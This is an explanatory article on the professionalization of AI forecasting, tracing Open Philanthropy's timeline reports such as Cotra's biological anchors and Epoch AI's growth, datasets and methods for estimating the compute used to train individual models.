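# Epoch AI and the professionalization of quantitative AI forecasting

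## How a funder's analysts came to forecast AI

Quantitative AI forecasting uses data and stated assumptions to estimate how fast artificial intelligence will improve and when it will reach particular levels of ability. Since 2022, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organization, has produced much of the data and many of the models in this field. Before that, the most detailed forecasts came from a few analysts at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. They wrote primarily for their employer, which had to decide how much to spend on addressing the risks of advanced AI and which work to fund.

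Their forecasts, like most later ones, are based on counts of computation. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the total number of FLOP it takes to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) until it performs well. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP.

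A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and amount of training data. Forecasters use these formulas to estimate how much data, and therefore how much compute, a much larger model would need. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time as methods improve, which is called algorithmic progress.

The analysts tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Holden Karnofsky (2016), one of the grantmaker's leaders, defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not depend on whether a machine is conscious or matches people at everything. AI that could do all the work of human scientists might qualify, and so might AI that could do, at similar cost, the tasks that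 make up most of the world's full-time jobs. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best known of the forecasts, used an economic version. Interviewed by Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described growth ten times faster than today's, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

### Why a grantmaker wanted dates

Karnofsky's 2016 post defined transformative AI and put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would find a chance of at least 1%. He wrote that without the 10% estimate, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area, but Open Philanthropy would not have ranked it so high.

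Karnofsky acknowledged that the evidence was thin. The most useful survey of AI researchers, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, implied a 10% chance of machines able to do most human professions by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). He suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts that anyone could investigate. Hardware trends added little. He relied instead on long technical discussions with three early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were close friends and, he conceded, not a representative sample. Outsiders could not check much of the reasoning because it rested on undocumented conversations.

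Five years later Cotra told Filan which decisions depended on the answer. The most important question was whether there was a compelling case, with a probability in the tens of percent, for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If there was, Open Philanthropy would move money to AI risk from other causes. It could also make more specific bets with that money, because over so short a period it had a good chance of already knowing which institutions would build the technology and which kinds of model they would use.

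If the earliest plausible date had been 40 years off, she would have favored slower investments, such as work with high-school students, long efforts to influence political parties, and education that takes a generation to have an effect. The right audience would have been people whose children might one day do AI research. A written argument was also useful because the grantmaker needed to persuade people to join the work, and could hardly do that with a hunch.

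### The reports

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had long before asked when a computer as powerful as a human brain would become available. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. His main method counts signals between cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

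Carlsmith compared his main range with estimates from three other methods. Scaling up from artificial networks that predict the activity of cells in the retina gave 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which he took as weak evidence that his main range was too low. The other two methods used the brain's energy budget and its communication bandwidth. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ below 10%. A graphics chip costing about $10,000 already ran at up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten of them would match his central estimate on paper, but they would still need the right software to think like a person. Cotra went on to estimate how much computation it would take to find that software.

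Tom Davidson forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) without reference to the brain. In his report on "semi-informative priors", he asked what someone should expect if they knew little more than how long researchers had been trying to build AGI and how much effort they had put in. Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* defines AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and no more expensively. Davidson counted each year since the field began in 1956 as a failed trial, and also tried counting researcher-years and compute. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, put the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with other plausible choices giving anything from 1% to 18%.

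Two more reports concerned economic growth. David Roodman extrapolated from the long-run history of the world economy, and Davidson examined whether AI could push annual growth above 30% before 2100. Karnofsky wrote in *AI Timelines* in 2021 that Roodman's projection implied growth of that order by some point between 2043 and 2065, and that Davidson had found no good economic reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. These results bear on whether a forecast of such an upheaval is too strange to consider, but they are not estimates of when AI will arrive.

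### Biological anchors, step by step

Cotra's report was the one that produced dates. It estimates when a developer will be able to afford the compute to train a single model that would transform the economy if many copies of it were put to work. The estimate combines how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods and how soon someone could pay for it.

For the first half, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took the brain and its evolution as rough guides. Her main formula is

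training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ and multiplied it by ten because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, although a transformative model might not need everything a brain can do. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴ if the ratio of computation to parameters stays the same as in 2020's networks. K and α (around 0.8) come from a scaling law that converts a model's size into the number of data points it must learn from.

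The effective horizon length, H, is the amount of experience in one data point, measured by how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. H is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be months for learning to acquire a new skill over several months. Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Since H multiplies the whole result, going from one second to one year raises the requirement about thirty-million-fold.

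Cotra therefore split these estimates into short, medium and long horizons, and added three other kinds of anchor. The genome anchor assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP, and she centered her estimate about a thousand times higher. For the evolution anchor, she assumed a population of 10²¹ ancestors, with an average brain about as powerful as a nematode worm's, at 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, they would have performed 10⁴¹ FLOP.

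Her assumptions for each anchor were as follows.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Maximum reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
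| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% | – | – |

The weights are judgments. Cotra made one correction based on market evidence. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and if a training run of that size were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already. She therefore ruled out requirements below that level and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and had little effect on the larger anchors.

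The second half of the calculation begins with algorithmic progress, where Cotra had the least to go on. She wrote that she had done "very little research" into it, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less, and the requirement halved about every 16 months across the six models. Cotra also had a colleague's reading of an older study by Katja Grace, which suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months.

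She then lengthened these times. Researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark but not to a transformative task that no model yet performs, and such a task might need advances on several problems at once. She used halving times of two to three years for most anchors and three and a half for the lifetime anchor, which equal efficiency gains of 22% to 41% a year. The gain for the image models was 68% a year, and Epoch AI later measured even faster gains. Cotra expected many readers to want a different adjustment, some in the opposite direction.

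Cotra forecast that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* says that Cotra considered her price figures the least robust in her report, and especially unreliable after 2040. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this sum would double every two years until 2040. Growth would then slow as spending approached a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy, a limit she set by comparison with projects such as the Manhattan Project.

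At these rates, the price of compute falls 64-fold between 2025 and 2040, and spending rises about 180-fold. If the compute needed to train a model halves every two years, it falls about 180-fold over the same period. Together, these changes would make a model that was two million times too expensive in 2025 affordable by 2040. If the requirement instead halved every 16 months, the rate found for image models, it would fall about 2,400-fold before any ceiling on progress is applied.

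For each year, the model divides projected spending by the projected price to get the largest affordable training run. It then calculates the probability that a run of that size would meet the requirement, after accounting for algorithmic progress. With Cotra's best guesses, that probability is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It reaches 50% in 2052, but she gave her median as 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

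The dates describe when training becomes affordable, which is only a proxy for when transformative AI appears. Cotra told Filan that specialized systems might transform the economy sooner, and that a lack of suitable data might cause delay even after the compute was cheap enough. The model's estimate of the compute required spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra thought this wide range was useful because people tended to believe human-level AI was either imminent or some 70 years away, and the report gave reasons for spreading probability over the decades between.

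The inputs on affordability also mattered a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, later replaced some of them with figures from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate prediction. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters expected much slower growth in spending and a slower fall in prices, and that using their figures, with the biological inputs unchanged, moved the model's median to about 2090.

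### How the analysts used outside experts

None of the authors was a specialist in every subject the reports drew on. Cotra's report began in discussions with two technical advisers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, though the conclusions were her own. Carlsmith, who noted that he was not a neuroscientist, consulted more than 30 experts, and Open Philanthropy published notes of many of the conversations. *Professor Shaul Druckmann* (2019), for example, records a discussion with a Stanford neurobiologist about the compute needed to model different processes in the brain. *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* covers communication within the brain and the physical limits on computing.

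The grantmaker also commissioned reviews. According to Karnofsky, machine-learning researchers reviewed biological anchors, economists reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth, and academics who study probability and uncertainty reviewed the report on semi-informative priors. Roodman's study was not reviewed separately, although much of its analysis went into Davidson's report on explosive growth. Colleagues also commented. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* presents an April 2020 critique in which Roodman objected mainly to what he called the ecumenical approach of Cotra's draft.

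Karnofsky acknowledged significant disagreements in the reviews but saw no case where a report contradicted a clear consensus. That is a modest standard, since most of these questions had no consensus. A reviewer who comments once on a draft also does not remeasure its inputs as new models appear. Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress still rested mainly on six image classifiers. She had circulated the report as a work in progress, asked people not to share it widely, and hoped others would do follow-on work.

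### A question without a field

By 2021 Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had the reports. He put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In *AI Timelines* he addressed the worry that more experts would be making the case for these numbers if it were good.

He answered that the experts did not exist, because no job or credential covers the whole question. Comparing a model with a brain takes knowledge of AI and neuroscience, estimating the cost of training takes curve-fitting, and judging the chance of explosive growth takes knowledge of economics and economic history.

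Karnofsky objected in particular to leaving the forecasting to AI researchers. He took surveys as a sign that they had not thought hard about the question, and he compared relying on them to asking solar power or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but building advanced systems is different from forecasting when they will arrive. The comparison also implies a conflict of interest, though he did not press the point. The comparison has limits, since Open Philanthropy's own forecasts had relied on advisers from AI laboratories from the start.

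Karnofsky then presented a skeptic's case against his own argument. The skeptic finds the claims wild and does not trust anyone, including himself, to assess them. The people discussing them are few, alike and cut off from outsiders, and their charts may only make a flattering story about their own place in history look rigorous. The skeptic would wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticized one another's work and reached the kind of agreement that exists on climate change. Karnofsky had felt much of this himself and agreed that the discussion was too insular, rejecting only the conclusion that people should wait for such agreement.

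He argued that waiting could take longer than the world has. If greenhouse-gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science did not yet exist, spending decades building the field before trying to cut emissions would be a bad idea. This argument is a reason to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't make the probabilities more accurate, and it should persuade only someone who already thinks an early date is reasonably likely.

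He also appealed to Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. When he and his colleagues first took their ideas to AI researchers and economists, they could not state them precisely enough for anyone to refute, and the reports were meant to fix that. He thought the central argument had survived the reviews, and that if better critics were ignoring it because it sounded silly, wider attention was the way to draw them out. He had a better case here, because a spreadsheet with a stated halving time can turn out to be wrong in a way that a private conversation cannot. The fact that the argument had survived review was weaker evidence for it, because the people who wanted it tested had also commissioned the reviewers.

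Karnofsky's last reply addressed the skeptic's general rule of ignoring every hypothesis until experts agree on it. Someone who follows that rule, he argued, will never be among the first to notice something important. He had seen the same problem at GiveWell, a charity evaluator where he used to work, because demanding randomized trials and robust data risks excluding some of the best opportunities to do good. He was willing to accept some risk of self-delusion to avoid this problem, and he thought the lack of consensus was a good reason to look harder for flaws before acting.

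Karnofsky doubted that AI forecasting suited a university department. He thought it was more like election forecasting than political science, and more like trading than academic economics, and he could not name a natural institutional home for it. Epoch AI started work the following year.

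## How Epoch AI was set up and what it set out to do

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models. Jaime Sevilla, now its director, had started a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020. According to Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, he was surprised to find nobody studying trends in the field systematically. He and Pablo Villalobos, who had heard him give a talk on AI at their high school, spent their spare time going through hundreds of papers.

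They started with parameter counts. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, an early call for volunteers, Sevilla conceded that this was hardly the most important thing to know about a model, but it was easy to estimate. He asked for an hour a week, and anyone who could work out the size of a standard image-recognition network from its design was qualified. Each entry needed a reference, a date, the system's main task and an explanation of the count that others could check. Sevilla called the rules for choosing systems "not very well defined". The group favored papers with more than 1,000 citations, systems that beat the previous best result by more than 10%, and systems they judged historically important.

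By the summer of 2021 the group had covered 139 systems. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* presents the dataset and the code for its interactive chart. Sevilla then asked for more collaborators, who would come to weekly meetings, read the papers he assigned and record the figures in a spreadsheet.

The group next studied training compute, which is harder to estimate and more useful to forecasters. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gave figures for 123 systems, three times as many as any earlier dataset, and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. The six authors belonged to six different institutions. Sevilla already had funding from Open Philanthropy, and Lennart Heim had done part of the work on a summer fellowship.

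### From volunteers to a nonprofit

The paper attracted enough attention for Sevilla to seek money from donors. In April 2022 the group held a retreat, decided to form an organization and picked its name with the help of a Twitter poll. Epoch AI's web pages give its founding year as either 2021 or 2022, depending on whether they include the volunteer period.

In its launch announcement, Epoch AI named seven founders: Sevilla, Villalobos, Heim, Tamay Besiroglu, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Their backgrounds ranged from statistics and economics to physics and software engineering. They planned to hire two to four full-time staff that summer, at salaries of $60,000 to $80,000. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, helped run the new organization and acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving donations on behalf of Epoch, which was not a separate legal entity. By its first impact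 report, Epoch had 13 people working the equivalent of nine full-time jobs.

Epoch AI left its sponsor in early 2025 and became an independent US charity. Its impact report for 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026) listed four board members: Sevilla; María de la Lama, head of operations; and Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, who both wrote early forecasts for the funder.

### Taking over from the funder's analysts

In its launch announcement, Epoch named Davidson as an adviser, along with Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who had studied how heavily deep learning depends on growing compute. Epoch also described a close collaboration with Open Philanthropy.

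In two of Epoch AI's first publications, Ho analyzed biological anchors and semi-informative priors, using diagrams to show how each conclusion depended on its inputs. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the probability of something that has never happened. After N failed years, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(N + 2). With 65 failed years between 1956 and 2021, that is 1/67, or about 1.5%.

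Ho explained why Davidson could not use the rule as it stood. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Davidson instead set the first-year probability, p, by looking at how long it had taken to develop other ambitious technologies and to settle well-known mathematical conjectures. He also used a number of "virtual successes", v, to control how quickly failures should lower the estimate. After N failures, the chance of success in the next year is

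v / (v/p + N)

If p is 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the chance to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson mostly used a v of 1 and found that p mattered most. Ho pointed out that the forecast therefore depends very heavily on the choice of comparison cases, and that this choice is subjective.

In early 2023 Open Philanthropy paid for more work of this kind. Its *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* records a grant for "worldview investigations", the label Ho had used for Open Philanthropy's own reports. David Roodman, who wrote Open Philanthropy's study of long-run growth, later worked with Epoch AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists him as co-author of a report on the falling price of AI.

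Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, left much of the measurement behind its AI timelines to Epoch AI but still drew its own conclusions. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages its AI governance and policy grants, described the arrangement in a survey that Epoch AI ran in 2025. He said that AI timelines were still a key question for the grantmaker's strategy, and that its staff were updating their own analysis, often with parameter values from Epoch AI's reports.

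### Trends and models as a loop

The founders planned two lines of research. In one, they would collect data on past trends in machine learning, then explain and extrapolate those trends. In the other, they would build quantitative models of when and how advanced AI might arrive. They would use the trend data to set the models' parameters, and use the models to identify which trends were most worth measuring.

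Davidson's model shows why it needed such data. In one version, he counted a trial each time the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system rose by 1%, instead of once a year. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 15% in this version, compared with 4% with yearly trials. Each doubling of compute counts as about 70 trials, so the result depends on how fast the largest training runs grow.

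Sevilla and colleagues noted that published estimates of the growth in training compute differed widely. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, using 15 systems, had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while Alex Lyzhov had found one of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. A larger dataset could help explain the gap.

Biological anchors shows how researchers can use a model to decide what to measure. Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from six image classifiers, so anyone who worked through her calculation could see that the rate deserved a proper study.

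However, records of past training runs do not show the effective horizon length, Cotra's biggest uncertainty, for a task that no model can yet perform.

Epoch AI has also been slow to check its own models against data. GATE, its 2025 model of AI development, automation and economic growth, still needed calibrating against real-world data when Epoch AI reviewed the year. Outsiders have used Epoch AI's data to check older models. In 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox used it to grade a model that Davidson had published in 2023.

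### From arrival dates to neutral evidence

Epoch AI's stated mission in 2022 was to clarify when and how transformative AI would be developed. Open Philanthropy's analysts had asked a very similar question. Epoch's intended readers were grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. The founders also wanted to build a field of AI forecasting, with shared tools and data.

Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) states a broader aim of improving society's understanding of AI's trajectory. Sevilla wrote there that the staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would be good for society, and that the organization took no side. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* now describes the purpose as helping people understand what is happening in AI from a neutral perspective. Epoch AI still makes forecasts, but its mission statement no longer mentions transformative AI.

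The data collection now covers much more than training runs. Epoch AI publishes most of the following. Stewart describes recent additions, as do Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

| Subject | What Epoch AI tracks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models | Training compute, parameters, data, cost and hardware for more than 3,200 systems since 1950 |
| Chips | Specifications and prices of more than 170 types, plus sales, owners, users, components and imports by country |
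| Data centers | Location, power capacity and construction schedules, from satellite images and permits; also more than 500 computing clusters |
| Companies | Revenue, funding, staff and computing capacity |
| Usage | Opinion polls, and metadata from 8.3 million ChatGPT messages |
| Benchmarks | Results on more than 40 tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reviews of the tests' quality |

The format of the work has also changed. In 2025 Epoch AI published 38 short data analyses, 2.7 times as many as in 2024, and 40 issues of a commentary newsletter, ten times as many. The number of longer reports and papers fell by 30%, to 14. None of the ten newest items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the last dated December 3, 2026, forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. They cover topics such as chip shipments, Anthropic's spending on compute and whether people can recognize AI-generated images.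 But ten items are a small sample, and *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's 2025 report for Google DeepMind, does extrapolate trends in compute, power and data to the end of the decade.

The change has made the work useful to people who reject the original premise. An economist can use figures on data-center construction without believing that transformative AI is coming. Readers can also check a figure for chip sales much sooner than a probability estimate for 2050. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a research group, told Epoch AI that all camps in Washington trusted its work. Epoch AI chose which survey replies to publish, so her comment is modest evidence of its reputation.

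The question that started the field now gets a less prominent answer. Someone who wants the probability of transformative AI within 20 years has to combine the series, or rely on someone else to do it, and that step requires the most contestable judgments. Epoch AI did once publish such a figure. Henshall reported in 2024 that one of its models gave a 50% chance by 2033, while Sevilla stressed that his colleagues' own predictions ranged from a decade to a century away. An organization that puts data first may also favor whatever is easy to count, as the volunteers did when they began with parameters.

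### Signs of professionalization

The visible signs that forecasting has become more professional are full-time jobs, shared data, written methods, outside review and regular users. The volunteers of 2021 had only some of these.

They had no full-time posts. At the end of 2025 Epoch AI had 21 full-time staff. Its *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists research engineers, a product designer and finance staff as well as researchers. In late 2026 it was recruiting an engineer to build cybersecurity tests and a producer of short videos, according to its *Join us in understanding the path of AI*.

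Data sharing came first, when the volunteers released their dataset and chart code in 2021. The 2026 data differs mostly in scale and upkeep. Anyone may download and reuse it under an open license.

The volunteers had some written methods, because contributors had to explain each parameter count. Epoch AI now publishes documentation for its databases and explains major revisions. When it changed the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, it told readers how far the scores had moved. Bogaart and colleagues reported an average change of about one point for models stronger than GPT-4.

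Progress on outside review is less clear. The 2022 compute paper's acknowledgments list 13 people, including Hernandez, Lyzhov and Girish Sastry, who had all worked on earlier estimates of the same trend. Epoch AI now describes its research as a mixture of peer-reviewed and working papers, and researchers at Google DeepMind have worked with it on a method for comparing benchmark scores. But it also publishes short analyses every week, which leaves little time for external review. Open Philanthropy had commissioned expert reviews of most of its major reports, so it is hard to say that Epoch AI does better on outside review.

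Epoch AI's clearest gain is its regular users. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI told Epoch AI that it was among the organizations he cited most often. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said his company used the method for comparing benchmark scores to understand its internal models.

Epoch AI's influence on policy is harder to establish. Henshall reports that a Dutch government paper on generative AI and an international report on AI safety commissioned by the British government both cite its work. The citations suggest that the work was useful to the writers, but not that it changed a decision. Heim told Henshall that the model database had been invaluable to policymakers setting compute thresholds, such as those in the EU's AI Act. Heim was a founder of Epoch AI and still affiliated with it, so he was well placed to know but not impartial.

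### Other organizations in the field

Sevilla has compared Epoch AI with Our World in Data, which publishes data on global trends; Stanford's AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI statistics; and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. He thought none was quite the right comparison. Organizations concerned with forecasting advanced AI differ mainly in where they get their evidence.

AI Impacts is older than Epoch AI and is best known for surveys of machine-learning researchers about when they expect AI to reach various levels of ability. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* (2022) describes it as working on strategic questions about advanced AI. The two organizations received grants in the same month, and Epoch AI's was more than five times larger. The Forecasting Research Institute also gathers people's judgments, through tournaments, while Epoch AI relies more on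 records of what developers have built and spent.

METR tests AI systems directly and is known for measuring the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its work overlaps with Epoch AI's benchmarking, and in 2025 it funded Epoch AI to develop a test in which models must build complete software projects.

Of these groups, the AI Futures Project works most closely on the original question. It published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Eli Lifland, one of its researchers, told Epoch AI that the group had used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how quickly AI software had recently been improving. The estimate became a parameter in the model it was preparing of when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will then improve.

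## Estimating the compute used to train one model

Developers often do not publish how much compute they used to train a model. When they do, Epoch AI enters the figure in its database. Otherwise, its staff estimate the figure from other available information. *Estimation*, a chapter of the database's documentation, describes two main methods. Staff either count the arithmetic operations that the model's design requires or work out how many operations the chips performed during training. If they know too little to use either method, they can infer the compute from the model's test scores.

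Epoch AI counts a multiplication and an addition performed together as two FLOP, which matches how chip makers usually state performance. An operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. A model's total includes the compute used to train any pretrained model it was built on. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose, in a separate column.

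### Counting operations

A neural network consists mostly of connections, and each one multiplies its input by a parameter. To process one token (a word or part of a word), the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per connection. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much. Together they come to 6 FLOP per parameter for every token, which gives a simple formula for language models:

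training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs through the same data several times, each run counts.

Llama 3.1-405B is an easy case, because Meta released the model openly and described how it was built. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI gives the same figure in its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and rates it as high-precision.

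The formula applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so the correct parameter count is the number active per token. If an eighth of the parameters are active, using the total count will overestimate the compute eightfold.

For other designs, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer. Its worked example is the network from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token. The researchers trained the network for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. Multiplying the FLOP per token by the number of tokens, and then by three to allow for the backward pass, gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

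With the paper's figure of 213 million parameters, the short formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, nearly 40% more. Most of the gap comes from the tables that turn words into lists of numbers. Epoch AI counts 62 million parameters in these tables, but looking up a word takes no arithmetic. An error of 40% is small for this kind of estimate.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever it has the details, because the hardware method usually requires assuming how busy the chips were.

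### Working from the hardware

The second method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed comes from the chip's specifications and depends on the number format, since a chip processes shorter numbers faster. Utilization is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Chips are idle part of the time while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and utilization in large training runs is typically 30% to 50%.

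Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI wrote that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning as much time as one Nvidia V100 chip would provide in 2,500 days. It did not give the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, as it expected of a major company in 2020, and at that setting a V100 can perform 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s. It also assumed 30% utilization. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the calculation is

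2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

So two of the four inputs are assumptions. Another of Epoch AI's examples, MedBERT, shows how much the number format can matter. Its developers trained it for a week on a single V100, but reported neither the number format nor whether they used the chip's tensor cores, circuits that speed up the multiplication of large blocks of numbers. Epoch AI estimates that this missing information alone could change the compute estimate fourfold. Applying the same factor to ImageGPT, and trying the top of the usual range for utilization, gives these results.

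| Assumptions for ImageGPT | Estimate (FLOP) | Compared with Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fast 16-bit arithmetic, 30% utilization | 8.1 × 10²¹ | – |
| Fast 16-bit arithmetic, 50% utilization | 1.4 × 10²² | 1.7 times higher |
| Arithmetic four times slower, 30% utilization | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 4 times lower |
| Arithmetic four times slower, 50% utilization | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 2.4 times lower |

A wrong guess about utilization causes a limited error in the estimate, because the plausible range is narrow. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger one, and analysts often have to guess the format from the model's date and the type of developer. For example, models from before 2019 typically used 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI now uses a language model to classify systems by number format, and it got 4% wrong in a check of 192 systems. This makes reading papers faster, but it can't identify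 a format that the developer didn't report.

Sometimes even the type of chip is unknown. Epoch AI may then assume, for example, that Google used the generation of its own chips that was current that year. It may also have to estimate the chip-time from typical training runs.

Epoch AI can also estimate compute from a model's training cost instead of details about its hardware. For Mistral Large, a French model, it used the known training cost and the price a cloud provider charged for chips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's comments suggested a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. From this, Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and recorded 3.4 × 10²⁵, close to the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

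### Inferring compute from test scores

Developers of many leading closed models disclose neither the size nor the hardware, so Epoch AI estimates the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. Its final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks. Epoch AI used this method for Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10²⁵) and GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵), though for the two Claude models it also had hints about cost or scale.

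Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute as if it were unknown. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. One of the worst was for DeepSeek-V2, where the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the developer had used 1.0 × 10²⁴. The estimate was too high in five of the seven individual comparisons that Epoch AI lists. This is weak evidence that the method tends to overestimate, since a fair coin gives at least five heads in seven tosses almost a quarter of the time.

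A better reason to expect the method to overestimate compute is that it attributes the whole score to compute, though a good score can also come from using compute more efficiently. A developer whose methods are more efficient than those behind the reference models will therefore appear to have used more compute than it did. To limit this problem, Epoch AI used only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released later than the other models in the exercise, judging that the true figure was probably lower than the scores would suggest. It excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 because they do much of their computation while answering, so their scores may relate differently to training compute.

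Video generators have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's Sora was probably trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, because viewers preferred its output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which had used slightly less, and because OpenAI had enough chips for a training run that large.

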